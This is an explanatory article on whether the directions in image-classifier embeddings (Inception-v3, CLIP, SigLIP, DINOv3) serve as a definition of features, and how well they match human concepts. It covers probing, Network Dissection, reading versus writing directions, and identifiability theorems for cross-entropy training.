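# Image classifier embeddings as a definition of features, and their fit with human concepts

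## Image classifiers and their embeddings

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "zebra" or "school bus". It first turns the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then uses the embedding to compute a score for each category. Pictures that look alike to people tend to have similar embeddings, so engineers also use embeddings to sort and search unlabelled photographs.

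Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute on the way to their outputs, have also used embeddings to define the features of an image. An embedding of 2,048 numbers is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and on one view, a feature is the position of that point along some direction in the space. Rival views tie features to single units of the network, or to properties that people have named beforehand. The embedding definition is practical because someone studying the output of an image generator can measure features in it without first listing human concepts. However, the definition does not guarantee that a direction means anything to a person.

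### From pixels to probabilities

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google. Its input is a picture of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. Layers of small filters slide over this grid and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. In later layers, the grid shrinks and the number of values at each position grows. Partway through the network there are 35 by 35 positions with 288 numbers each, then 17 by 17 with 768, and finally 8 by 8 with 2,048. A pooling step then averages the 64 remaining positions into one list of 2,048 numbers. This list is the embedding, usually written *h*, and the part of the network that produces it is the encoder.

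The rest of the network is the readout, a table of weights *W* with one row for each category. Inception-v3 has 1,000 categories, taken from ImageNet, a photo collection that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. Each row holds 2,048 weights, so the readout has about two million of the network's just under 25 million weights, and the encoder does nearly all of the computation.

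A smaller case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, *h* = (3, 1), and the classifier knows only two animals. The zebra row of *W* is (1, 0.5) and the horse row is (1, −0.5). To get a score, the readout takes the dot product of *h* with each row, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

- zebra: 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5
- horse: 3 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 2.5

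(Real readouts usually also add a constant for each class.) The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the probability of class *i* is exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₖ)). Here the two exponentials are about 33.1 and 12.2, so the probability of zebra is 33.1 / 45.3, or about 0.73.

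Only the gap between the scores affects that result, and the gap comes entirely from the second entry of *h*, because the first entry adds 3 to both scores. If the second entry were −1 instead of 1, the two scores would swap and the probability of zebra would fall to 0.27. This arithmetic doesn't show that the second entry measures stripes, since it would be the same if the entry tracked the dry grass that often surrounds zebras in photographs.

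The dot product can also measure an embedding along any direction, including directions that belong to no class. A direction is a vector of length 1. The zebra row has length √1.25, about 1.118, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.894, 0.447). The dot product of *h* with this direction is 3.13. This is the projection of *h* on the zebra direction, which is how far the point lies from the origin along that direction. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of *h* (√10, about 3.16), which gives a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle. It is 0.99 for *h* and the zebra row, an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.71 for *h* and the horse row, an angle of 45 degrees.

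Doubling *h* to (6, 2) doubles its projections and raises the probability of zebra to 0.88, but does not change either cosine similarity. A study that reports "similarity" may therefore rank the same pictures differently from one that reports "value along a direction".

### Why the layer before the readout

Each layer of a network turns the picture into numbers. By convention, "embedding" means the output of the last layer before the readout, as *Datamodels* (2022) notes. Part of the reason is that the readout receives only this output, *h*, so two pictures with the same *h* get the same classification. Another part is that the readout only multiplies and adds, so moving *h* along a direction changes every score in proportion to the distance moved. The same step at an earlier layer would pass through further non-linear operations, making its effects harder to predict.

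Another reason is how the network is trained. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that the usual training objective acts directly on the final layer, adjusting the network until a linear readout can separate the classes there. Any separation in earlier layers is a by-product. They tested this with probes, which are small linear classifiers fitted to the output of one layer while the network stays fixed. In ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, a probe on the raw pixels had a validation error of 99%. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 77% around the middle of the network and 31% after the last block, with an almost unbroken decline in between.

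Later layers cannot contain more information than earlier ones, because each layer works only from the output of the one before. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw image data in hexadecimal. The printout holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. An encoder discards some information and arranges the rest so that a dot product can extract it.

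Researchers know fairly well what information is lost as an image passes through a classifier. Probing studies of vision networks, summarised in *Lost in the Hype* (2026), find edges and textures in early layers, then parts of objects, then whole objects. Other researchers have tried to reconstruct the image from a given layer. Shallow layers yield something close to the original photograph, while deeper ones preserve mostly what stays constant when details change. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that such reconstructions also reflect the reconstructing network's bias toward images that look like photographs.

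The hierarchy of categories also emerges through the layers. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compares distances between classes inside ResNet-50 with their distances in WordNet, a dictionary database that places "zebra" under "equine" and "equine" under "mammal". The correlation is 0.06 after the first group of layers, 0.20 after the second, 0.49 after the third, and 0.58 just before the readout. The final embedding therefore reflects, at least in outline, a classification that people drew up. Film grain or the exact height of the horizon is probably easier to detect in earlier layers.

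The pictures may also vary mainly along fewer directions than the number of dimensions in the space suggests. In the embeddings that *Datamodels* examines, ten directions account for 90% of the variation among training pictures. The pictures may hardly differ along most of the infinitely many directions in such a space.

### Encoders trained without a list of classes

Much current work on embeddings uses networks that are not strictly classifiers. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. Training adjusts the two together so that a picture's vector lies closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch. SigLIP, from Google, treats every pairing of a picture with a caption as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the two belong together. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues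 (2025) trained its successor on batches of about 32,000 captioned pictures, which makes roughly a billion such questions per batch. The pictures came from a collection of 10 billion web images with text in 109 languages.

Meta's DINO models are trained without labels or captions. Two copies of a network, the "student" and the "teacher", receive differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture, and training pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to about 1.7 billion images selected from some 17 billion public Instagram pictures, along with smaller collections. They also added pictures resembling those in established research datasets, and a tenth of the training batches consisted purely of ImageNet photographs, without their labels.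 If DINO directions match human categories, people's choice of training pictures may be part of the reason.

The embedding definition also applies to all of these models, because a readout is easy to add afterwards. For DINO, researchers keep the encoder fixed and fit a readout to labelled examples. In a shortened DINOv3 training run, such a readout classified 87.2% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. CLIP and SigLIP don't need this fitting, because their text encoder turns a caption such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector that serves as the cat row of *W*. The image and text encoders usually scale their vectors to length 1, so the score is the cosine similarity. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) describes ordinary classifiers, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO in the same way, as an encoder followed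 by a linear readout. If a network ends in something more complicated, the paper counts everything before the last linear step as part of the encoder.

### One embedding per image or one per patch

Most of these newer encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and repeatedly mixes information between the vectors. It outputs one vector per patch. A mid-sized DINOv3 model, as *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) describes it, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and vectors of 768 numbers, so a picture 224 pixels square gives 196 patch vectors. The largest DINOv3 model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The models also have a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and learns to summarize the whole picture, and a few register tokens, which *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*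 (2025) describes as storage for image-wide statistics that would otherwise contaminate the patch vectors.

To get a single embedding, researchers take the class token, average the patch vectors, or, as in SigLIP 2, combine the patches with learned weights. The choice affects what a feature value means. With plain averaging, the picture's value along a direction is the average of its patches' values. Inception-v3's last grid, for example, has 64 positions. If four of them have a value of 16 along some direction and the rest have 0, the picture's value is 1. It is also 1 if every position has a value of 1. If that direction represents stripiness, someone who sees only the pooled embedding can't tell a small, vividly striped object from faint stripiness all over.

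Patch vectors distinguish the two cases. Taking the dot product with each patch produces a map of where in the picture the value is high. Siméoni and colleagues draw similar maps by picking one patch and colouring all the others by their cosine similarity to it. The maps were clean early in training, but later showed high similarity for more and more unrelated patches. Over the same period, the model kept getting better at classifying whole pictures, but after about 200,000 training steps it began to get worse at outlining objects. The patch vectors had been growing more similar to the class token. The researchers fixed this by adding a training term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. Without such a correction, a patch's embedding may contain as much information about the whole picture as about the patch.

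With newer encoders, it is again unclear which layer to use. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model at Meta and tested each layer on a range of tasks. The middle layers came close to the best specialised models at detecting objects and estimating depth, but performance on most such tasks dropped sharply towards the final layers. They attribute this to the last few layers producing the single vector that is matched to the caption, which requires little information about exact positions.

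*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compares layers, and eight points inside each layer, using nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 image datasets. Probes at the best point beat probes on the usual final output by up to 10 percentage points. The best point was in the last layer more often than in any other, but usually at an intermediate step within it. The advantage grew as the test images differed more from the training data, and it was large for quick hand-drawn doodles and close to zero for flowers and pets.

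Given these results, the convention remains a sensible default for ordinary photographs. But an image has no single embedding, because the embedding depends on the choice of network, layer and pooling method. A property with no clear direction under one choice may have one under another. To avoid relying on one choice, some researchers use several encoders side by side, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* when they compare real with generated images.

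### From directions to concepts

Much research on embeddings starts from human concepts. In the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, such as "eye" or "bearded", and asks whether and how well a vector inside the network represents it. The results are often encouraging, but only partly. Uselis and colleagues used pictures that vary in known properties, such as shape, size, colour and position. They computed a vector for each value of each property by averaging the embeddings of all pictures that share it, then checked how closely the sum of the relevant vectors reproduced each picture's embedding. Even within the part of the space that matters for telling these properties apart, the sums accounted for only about 40 to 60% of the variation, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline.

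That was a favourable test because the researchers knew beforehand which properties to look for. The embedding definition instead counts any direction as a feature, without specifying what, if anything, it corresponds to. In the two-number example, the second entry decided between zebra and horse, and it could have represented stripes or grass. With 2,048 numbers and no list of candidate properties, it is similarly unclear whether any given direction represents something a person could recognise and use.

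## What it means to call a direction a feature

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of a neural network and that they correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. A neuron, or unit, is one entry in the list of numbers that a layer outputs. For the embedding, this proposal becomes an exact definition in which every direction *u* defines one feature, whose value for a picture *x* is the dot product *u* · *f*(*x*), where *f* is the encoder.

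A picture's value along a direction is a number, so deciding whether the picture counts as striped also takes a threshold. Some properties have no direction. Suppose four pictures have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only the second and third have the property. Along any direction, the values of those two add up to the same total as the values of the other two, so a linear readout can't separate the pairs with any threshold. Further non-linear layers could still separate them.

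Papers also use "feature" in two other senses, sometimes without distinguishing them. In one, the features of a picture are its whole embedding, often called the "feature vector" in computer vision papers. In the other, a feature is a single coordinate, or neuron. For the earlier example *h* = (3, 1), the whole embedding is (3, 1), the coordinates are 3 and 1, and the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2.6. Inception-v3 gives each picture one embedding, which has 2,048 coordinates and a value along each of infinitely many directions. Findings about one of these don't necessarily apply to the others. For example, even if a neuron has no clear meaning, some other direction may have one.

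### Rival definitions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to define a feature satisfactorily and considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that people understand, or a property for which a sufficiently large network will reliably have a neuron. They wrote the paper with the third in mind but did not want to commit to it. Their test cases included "cat" and "car", which seem to be features, and "cat+car", which seems to be a mixture of features. Another test case was a property that is useful to a network but that nobody understands.

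| Definition of a feature | Is "cat+car" a feature? | Is a property nobody understands a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Yes | Yes |
| A property people understand | Unclear | No |
| A property for which large enough networks reliably have a neuron | Probably not | Possibly |
| The value along a direction in the embedding | Yes, if "cat" and "car" are | Yes, if it has a direction |

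All four definitions can include "cat" and "car", but the embedding definition also includes their mixture. Suppose an encoder places cats along (1, 0) and cars along (0, 1). The direction halfway between them is (0.71, 0.71). A cat at (4, 0) and a car at (0, 4) both have a value of 2.8 along this direction, and a picture of a cat sitting on a car, at (4, 4), has a value of 5.7. The definition counts this direction as a feature just as much as the other two. Defining features as arbitrary functions is looser still, since it would include whether a picture has an even number of blue pixels. Elhage and colleagues thought that definition missed what was special about the features they had observed, which form reliably across different models.

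Requiring features to be understandable to people does not clearly rule out the mixture either. Anyone can pick out the pictures that contain a cat or a car, and ordinary words often cover such combinations, as "vehicle" covers cars, lorries and boats. What people understand also changes. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1, an earlier relative of Inception-v3, that respond to fine patterns on one side of a small region and coarse patterns on the other. The neurons puzzled them until they worked out that this contrast helps find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Under this requirement, the neurons would have started to represent a feature only when the researchers understood them.

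The definition based on large networks avoids that problem. It also gives a possible answer for 4e:55, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated pictures that excite this neuron and saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common look. A larger network might have separate neurons for these things, but it is hard to say how large it would have to be. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular. *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, a question on an online forum, objects that the definition leaves open which things a large network would have neurons for, and says there is no reason to expect networks to process images as people do.

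Elhage and colleagues illustrate a feature that people might not understand by imagining that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has discovered an important chemical structure unknown to chemists. It would be odd to deny that this was a feature just because no chemist had described it yet. The embedding definition handles this case well because it doesn't require a feature to be a human-realisable concept, meaning a property that people can recognise in new pictures, describe so that others agree, and deliberately check for or bring about. A direction can be a feature without meeting any of these conditions.

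### Reading and writing directions

Even when a property is linear, "its direction" can mean two things. Suppose two latent factors (underlying properties of the scene), the amount of stripes *z*₁ and the amount of dry grass *z*₂, determine an embedding (*z*₁ + *z*₂, *z*₂). Adding one unit of stripes always moves the embedding by (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the writing direction for stripes. Adding one unit of grass moves it by (1, 1).

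The dot product with (1, −1) measures stripes, because (*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *z*₂ = *z*₁. The reading direction for stripes is therefore (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) at length 1, which is 45 degrees from the writing direction, (1, 0). The dot product with (1, 0) gives *z*₁ + *z*₂, so it does not measure stripes alone.

Using either the reading direction or the writing direction in place of the other causes errors. A striped animal on bare ground, with *z*₁ = 3 and *z*₂ = 0, has the embedding (3, 0). A field of grass with no stripes, with *z*₁ = 0 and *z*₂ = 3, has the embedding (3, 3). Both have the value 3 along the writing direction, so a detector that used it would score the field as stripy as the animal. Moving along the reading direction to add stripes to the animal would change its embedding from (3, 0) to (4, −1). That point corresponds to 5 units of stripes and −1 unit of grass, which no picture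 can have.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use the same vectors to show that a linear model's weights depend largely on the signals it has to cancel out. Suppose the writing direction for stripes stays at (1, 0). If the writing direction for grass were (0, 1), the reading direction for stripes would also be (1, 0), but if grass's were (1, 2), it would be (1, −0.5). The researchers then examined neurons in VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and found that a direction learned from the data captured more of the relevant information in a neuron's input than the neuron's weights did. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports a similar gap in simulated data for concept activation vectors, which are directions that researchers fit to examples of a named concept.

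If the embedding is *h* = *Az*, where *z* is a list of factors, the columns of the matrix *A* are the writing directions. If *A* has an inverse, the rows of the inverse are the reading directions. Each reading direction is perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other factors, and it matches its own factor's writing direction only if that direction is also perpendicular to the others. When there are more factors than dimensions, which is called superposition, *A* has no inverse and linear reading is at best approximate. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), therefore treat linear writing and linear reading as separate hypotheses about language models. They prove that assuming both is meaningfully stronger than assuming linear writing alone.

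The embedding definition treats a feature as a direction for reading an embedding, since the feature's value is the dot product of the two. The rows of a classifier's readout are also reading directions. The zebra row is used to score an embedding for "zebra", but it may point in a different direction from the one the embedding moves in when a zebra is added to the image.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, look for both directions at once, without labels. They use patch embeddings from the last convolutional layer of five networks, including Inception-v3. They first learn a set of reading directions, each with a threshold, so that a typical patch passes only a few thresholds. They require this because a patch usually shows only a few of the many things it could show.

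They then estimate each writing direction by dividing the covariance between the embedding and the value read by the variance of that value. In the example of stripes and grass, this gives the correct answer, (1, 0), when the two vary independently. But if striped animals usually stand in grass, the estimate leans towards grass. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, it is (1.5, 0.5). To reduce such errors, the researchers use only patches that pass the concept's threshold, and they push each reading direction towards a right angle with the other concepts' writing directions.

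A further step links the pairs to the network's classifications. The researchers shift the patch embeddings to a point where every concept detector's output is uncertain, and favour directions for which the network's class prediction also becomes uncertain there. Without this step, the method might find clear patterns that don't affect the network's output.

On artificial data with three known concepts in eight dimensions, the method recovered the correct writing directions. The correct directions are not known for real networks, so the researchers took photographs containing a concept, changed the pixels to increase the concept's value along the reading direction, and tracked how the embeddings moved. If the pairs are right, the embeddings should move along the writing direction, even though the pixel changes did not use it. In two networks, about 90% of the writing directions had a cosine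 similarity above 0.7 with the observed movement.

The reading direction shows where in a picture a concept appears, and the writing direction shows how the concept affects a class score. Combining the two gives how much the concept contributes to the score in each patch of the picture. For a photograph that a network correctly classified as a baseball field, the largest positive contributions came from the concepts labelled "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", and from the absence of a train and a forest road. The labels come from an automatic matching procedure and can be wrong.

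### Which directions count

Many directions in an embedding space have no effect on the classification. Inception-v3's readout has 1,000 rows for 2,048 dimensions, so movement within a subspace of at least 1,048 dimensions changes no class score. A random direction is also mostly unrelated to any particular concept. In 2,048 dimensions, its cosine similarity with a given direction is typically about 0.02, so the two are almost at right angles. To be useful, the embedding definition needs a rule for which directions count as features.

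The readout gives no reason to count only the coordinates as features, since rotating *h* and every row of *W* together leaves all the scores unchanged. In the two-number example, a 90-degree turn changes *h* from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and the zebra row from (1, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1), and the score is still 3.5. As Elhage and colleagues explain, coordinates become special only if something in the network treats them separately. A common example is the ReLU function, which replaces each negative entry with zero, so it would leave (3, 1) unchanged but change (−1, 3) to (0, 3). This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

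Two well-known experiments tested whether single neurons are more meaningful than random directions, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For each network, they took pictures it had not seen in training and found those with the highest values on single neurons and on random directions. Each set of top pictures seemed to share some property, whether it came from a neuron or a random direction. One random direction in the digit network, for example, seemed to pick out a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lay in "the space, rather than the individual units".

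In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well neurons match concepts instead of judging by eye. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they highlighted the places where its value was in the top 0.5% for the whole collection. For each concept, they then divided the overlap between the highlighted area and the concept's area by the combined area. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the result exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a neuron would pass as a lamp detector if its highlighted area and the lamps each covered 100 pixels and shared only 10 of them, for a score of 10/190, or about 0.05.

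The researchers applied this method to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. They then rotated the layer's output at random and repeated the count. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can classify exactly as well as before. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, rotation also significantly reduced the count in two more AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet.

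The experiments' results differ partly because they covered different parts of the range of values. After a random rotation of 256 neurons, each new coordinate mixes all of them, with typical weights of about 1/16. A neuron that detected lamps therefore contributes only a little to any one coordinate. Yet the few pictures with the highest values on a coordinate probably excite the same handful of heavily weighted neurons, so they look alike. Their resemblance is weak evidence of what the direction measures in ordinary pictures, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain the network's behaviour on the rest of its inputs.

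They also described each group of pictures after seeing it, which makes it easier to find a shared property. One of their captions, "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", names two properties. Bau and colleagues fixed their list of concepts in advance, but a direction that tracks something missing from the list scores nothing. They also counted distinct concepts, not matching directions, so twenty rotated coordinates that all match "sky" add only one to the total. The share of directions with some recognisable meaning may therefore have fallen by less than 80%.

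Still, the rotation test is the better evidence, because it applies the same fixed standard before and after the rotation. It shows that neurons in this layer match named concepts much more often than random directions do. It does not show the same for the final embedding, since AlexNet has two more layers between this one and the readout. The earlier experiment is mainly a warning against naming a direction from its top pictures alone. When Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors in InceptionV1, they also looked at pictures that activate the neurons only moderately, drew artificial curves at many angles, and rebuilt the detectors with weights set by hand.

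Neurons match labelled concepts better than random directions do, but researchers have found directions that match them better still. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched for the rotation of the space in which each patch exceeds the threshold on as few coordinates as possible. By their measures, the resulting directions matched the concepts better than the neurons did. The 2025 method drops the requirement that the directions be at right angles to one another.

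Doumanoglou and colleagues compared 2,048 directions learned in this way on Inception-v3 with its 2,048 neurons and with the directions along which its embeddings vary most. They used Network Dissection to assign a concept to each direction. On average, 85% of the patches that a learned direction picked out contained its concept, compared with 58% for neurons and 26% for the directions of greatest variation. However, the learned directions picked out only 31% of the patches that contained their concept. The learned directions also had an advantage, because the researchers had learned them from Broden pictures, though without the labels.

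The directions that were easiest to interpret were often not the ones that affected the network most. In ResNet18, a smaller classifier trained on places, the directions of greatest variation were the hardest to interpret but had the largest average effect on the predictions. Their effect was only slightly larger than that of the learned directions in Inception-v3, and it was smaller in VGG16. The researchers suggest that a direction mixing several concepts can influence many classes, while a clear concept matters for only a few.

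### Linear features and interpretable features

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 post about language models, Lewis Smith distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. He thinks there is good evidence for the weak version, that networks represent some or many features as directions. He finds the strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features this way, much more speculative, because finding more examples of features that are directions does not rule out features of another kind.

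A further claim is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption and points out that it does not follow even from the strong version. His example is a counter in a computer program, which records how many times a step has run. A network could store such a counter along a direction and rely on it, although the counter would match nothing in the input. Someone who looked only at which inputs gave it a high value would struggle to understand it.

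He also doubts that the world divides into simple concepts in only one way. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is any simpler. A network can represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a method that searches for more might find nine, one for each coloured shape. All nine would be easy to understand, but the list wouldn't show that the network treats colour and shape separately.

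Some knowledge may not correspond to any direction. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it selects a move because of a very deep search, the reason may not exist as a variable anywhere in the system. Smith calls such knowledge tacit, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

In the discussion of the post, one reader argued that researchers could not tell with current techniques whether the strong version was false, or whether it was true and the features were hard for people to understand. Smith replied that a structure that had a clear function but did not fit the direction model would count against the strong version. Another participant thought progress depended on first defining features without referring to human interpretation. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and titled the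 post "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He also thought the view had become much less common among interpretability researchers.

The claim that features are directions is easier to defend for an image classifier's final embedding than for a whole network, because the readout only multiplies and adds. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that scaling up the activations in earlier layers can switch later neurons on or off, so a direction there may have a different effect at different strengths.

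However, none of this makes the directions interpretable. Even the zebra row of the readout has a name only because people named the class.

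## Why training on labels can produce meaningful directions

Researchers can often read properties such as size, lighting and position from an ordinary classifier's embedding with a dot product, even though training rewarded the classifier only for correct class names. It isn't obvious why this works, because a network could separate zebras from horses without having a separate direction for each of these properties.

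One explanation comes from identifiability theory, which studies when a model has to recover the hidden variables behind its data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the embedding of the best possible classifier is a linear function of these variables. Each variable then has a reading direction, as the embedding definition requires.

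### A model of labelled pictures

The proof starts from a simplified account of where labelled pictures come from:

- Each picture has a list of *d* latent factors, *z*, which might include the lighting or the size of an animal. The list is a vector of length 1, so all possible lists lie on a sphere.
- Each class has a typical list, *v*, and its members cluster around it. The probability of a list *z* is proportional to exp(κ *v* · *z*), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. This is roughly a bell curve on a sphere.
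- All classes are equally common. There are at least *d* + 1 of them, and the differences between their typical lists cover every direction in the space of factors.
- A continuous function turns the factors into pixels, and it never produces the same picture from two different lists.

The classifier has a continuous encoder with *d* outputs and a linear readout. The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the embedding equals *Mz*, where *M* is a fixed invertible matrix.

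The argument uses the odds between pairs of classes. Suppose there are two factors, build and stripes, and κ is 2. The typical zebra is (0.8, 0.6) and the typical horse is (0.8, −0.6). For a picture with factors *z*, the log-odds of zebra over horse are κ times the dot product of *z* with the typical zebra minus the typical horse. That difference is (0, 1.2), so the log-odds are 2.4 times the stripes factor. A picture with factors (0.6, 0.8) has log-odds of 1.92, or odds of about 6.8 to 1.

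Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The network's log-odds of zebra over horse are the difference between the two scores, which is the dot product of the embedding with the difference between the zebra and horse rows. At that minimum, this dot product must equal the true log-odds for every picture, which are 2.4 times the stripes factor. The difference between the two rows is therefore a reading direction for stripes, even though the labels don't include stripes.

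A third class with a different build would give a reading direction for another combination of the factors. Three classes are enough for two factors, and in general *d* + 1 classes can be enough for *d* factors. Each factor is then a weighted sum of score gaps, and so a linear function of the embedding.

This argument does not depend on the names of the classes. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar theorem for DIET, a method that treats every picture as its own class and trains the network to recognise altered versions of it. They conclude that almost any classification task works if the data have the assumed clusters.

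### Tests with known factors

To test the theorem, Reizinger and colleagues generated factors from the assumed clusters, scrambled them with an invertible neural network and trained a classifier on the result. They then fitted a linear map from the embedding back to the factors and measured R², the share of the factors' variation that the map accounts for in new data. R² was 99.8% with five factors and 100 classes, 97.2% with ten factors and 82.1% with twenty. Replacing up to 80% of the labels with random ones hardly reduced how well the map recovered the factors.

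Tighter clusters were a bigger problem. Raising κ from 10 to 50 lowered R² from 99.8% to 65.5%, even though the data still met every assumption. The classes hardly overlap in such data, so a network can get close to the lowest loss with coarse features, and training then almost stalls. The theorem describes a perfect optimum, which ordinary training may never approach. Real photographs may present the same problem, because many ImageNet classes, such as zebras and school buses, are easy to tell apart.

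The researchers next used DisLib, a group of datasets that record the factors behind each picture. They trained a small ResNet to predict only the object's category, then tried to predict the other factors linearly from its 512-number embedding. The table gives the correlation between true and predicted values for some of these factors, with predictions from the raw pixels for comparison.

| Dataset and factor | From pixels | From the embedding |
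|---|---|---|
| dSprites, size | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Cars 3D, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

These correlations are high, but the theorem does not explain all of them. In dSprites, three shapes appear in every combination of size and position, so the label gives no information about position. A network could classify the shapes perfectly and discard position. The proof also requires at least *d* + 1 classes, which is 513 for a 512-number embedding, and here there are only three. Position probably survives because nothing in training removes it. A comparison with an untrained network would have shown how much the labels contributed,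 but the only baseline in this test was the pixels.

The last test used ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet photographs in which people marked how each one differs from a typical picture of its class, for example by being darker. Reizinger and colleagues took a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet labels, and fitted linear classifiers to predict each of 17 properties. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. In most cases the predictions were significantly better than chance, including for shape and texture properties. Linear classifiers could also predict brightness and darkness from the pixels or from untrained networks.

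"Better than chance" is a much weaker result than the theorem's exact recovery, since even a faint linear trace of a property in the embedding could be enough. The researchers also describe the marked properties as stand-ins that are probably not the true latent factors. The ImageNet-X results are therefore consistent with the theory, but they can't show that it explains why the properties are readable.

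### What "up to a linear map" leaves open

Even where the theorem holds exactly, the matrix *M* is unknown, and labels alone can't determine it. For any invertible matrix *B*, replacing every embedding *h* with *Bh* and the readout *W* with *WB*⁻¹ leaves all scores unchanged, because *WB*⁻¹*Bh* = *Wh*. The 90-degree turn described earlier is one example of *B*, but *B* can also stretch or slant the space.

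In the earlier example, *h* was (3, 1), the zebra row was (1, 0.5) and the horse row was (1, −0.5). Let *B* add the second coordinate to the first:

- The embedding becomes (4, 1).
- The zebra row becomes (1, −0.5), and the score is still 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.
- The horse row becomes (1, −1.5), and the score is still 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

If the first coordinate originally measured build and the second measured stripes, the first now measures their sum. The two networks give the same answer for every picture, so no amount of labelled data could distinguish them.

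The embedding definition still holds after this change because it counts every direction. Any value that could be read from *h* along one direction can be read from *Bh* along another, apart from a change of scale. But we cannot tell from the labels which directions correspond to single factors. Even if we know that a 2,048-dimensional space has a direction for stripes, we still have to find it, usually with labelled examples of stripes.

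The change also alters angles, raising the cosine similarity between the zebra and horse rows from 0.6 to 0.87. Two equally good classifiers can therefore give different similarities for the same two classes. For DIET, Reizinger and colleagues show that fixing the length of the embeddings at 1 narrows the ambiguity to rotations and reflections. These preserve angles but still leave the individual factors mixed.

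### How many dimensions the labels need

The first theorem assumes that the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) drop this assumption and the one about the sphere. They assume only that the true log-odds between classes are linear in the factors, that the pictures determine the factors, and that training reaches the optimum. Their result depends on *n*′, the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the class probabilities.

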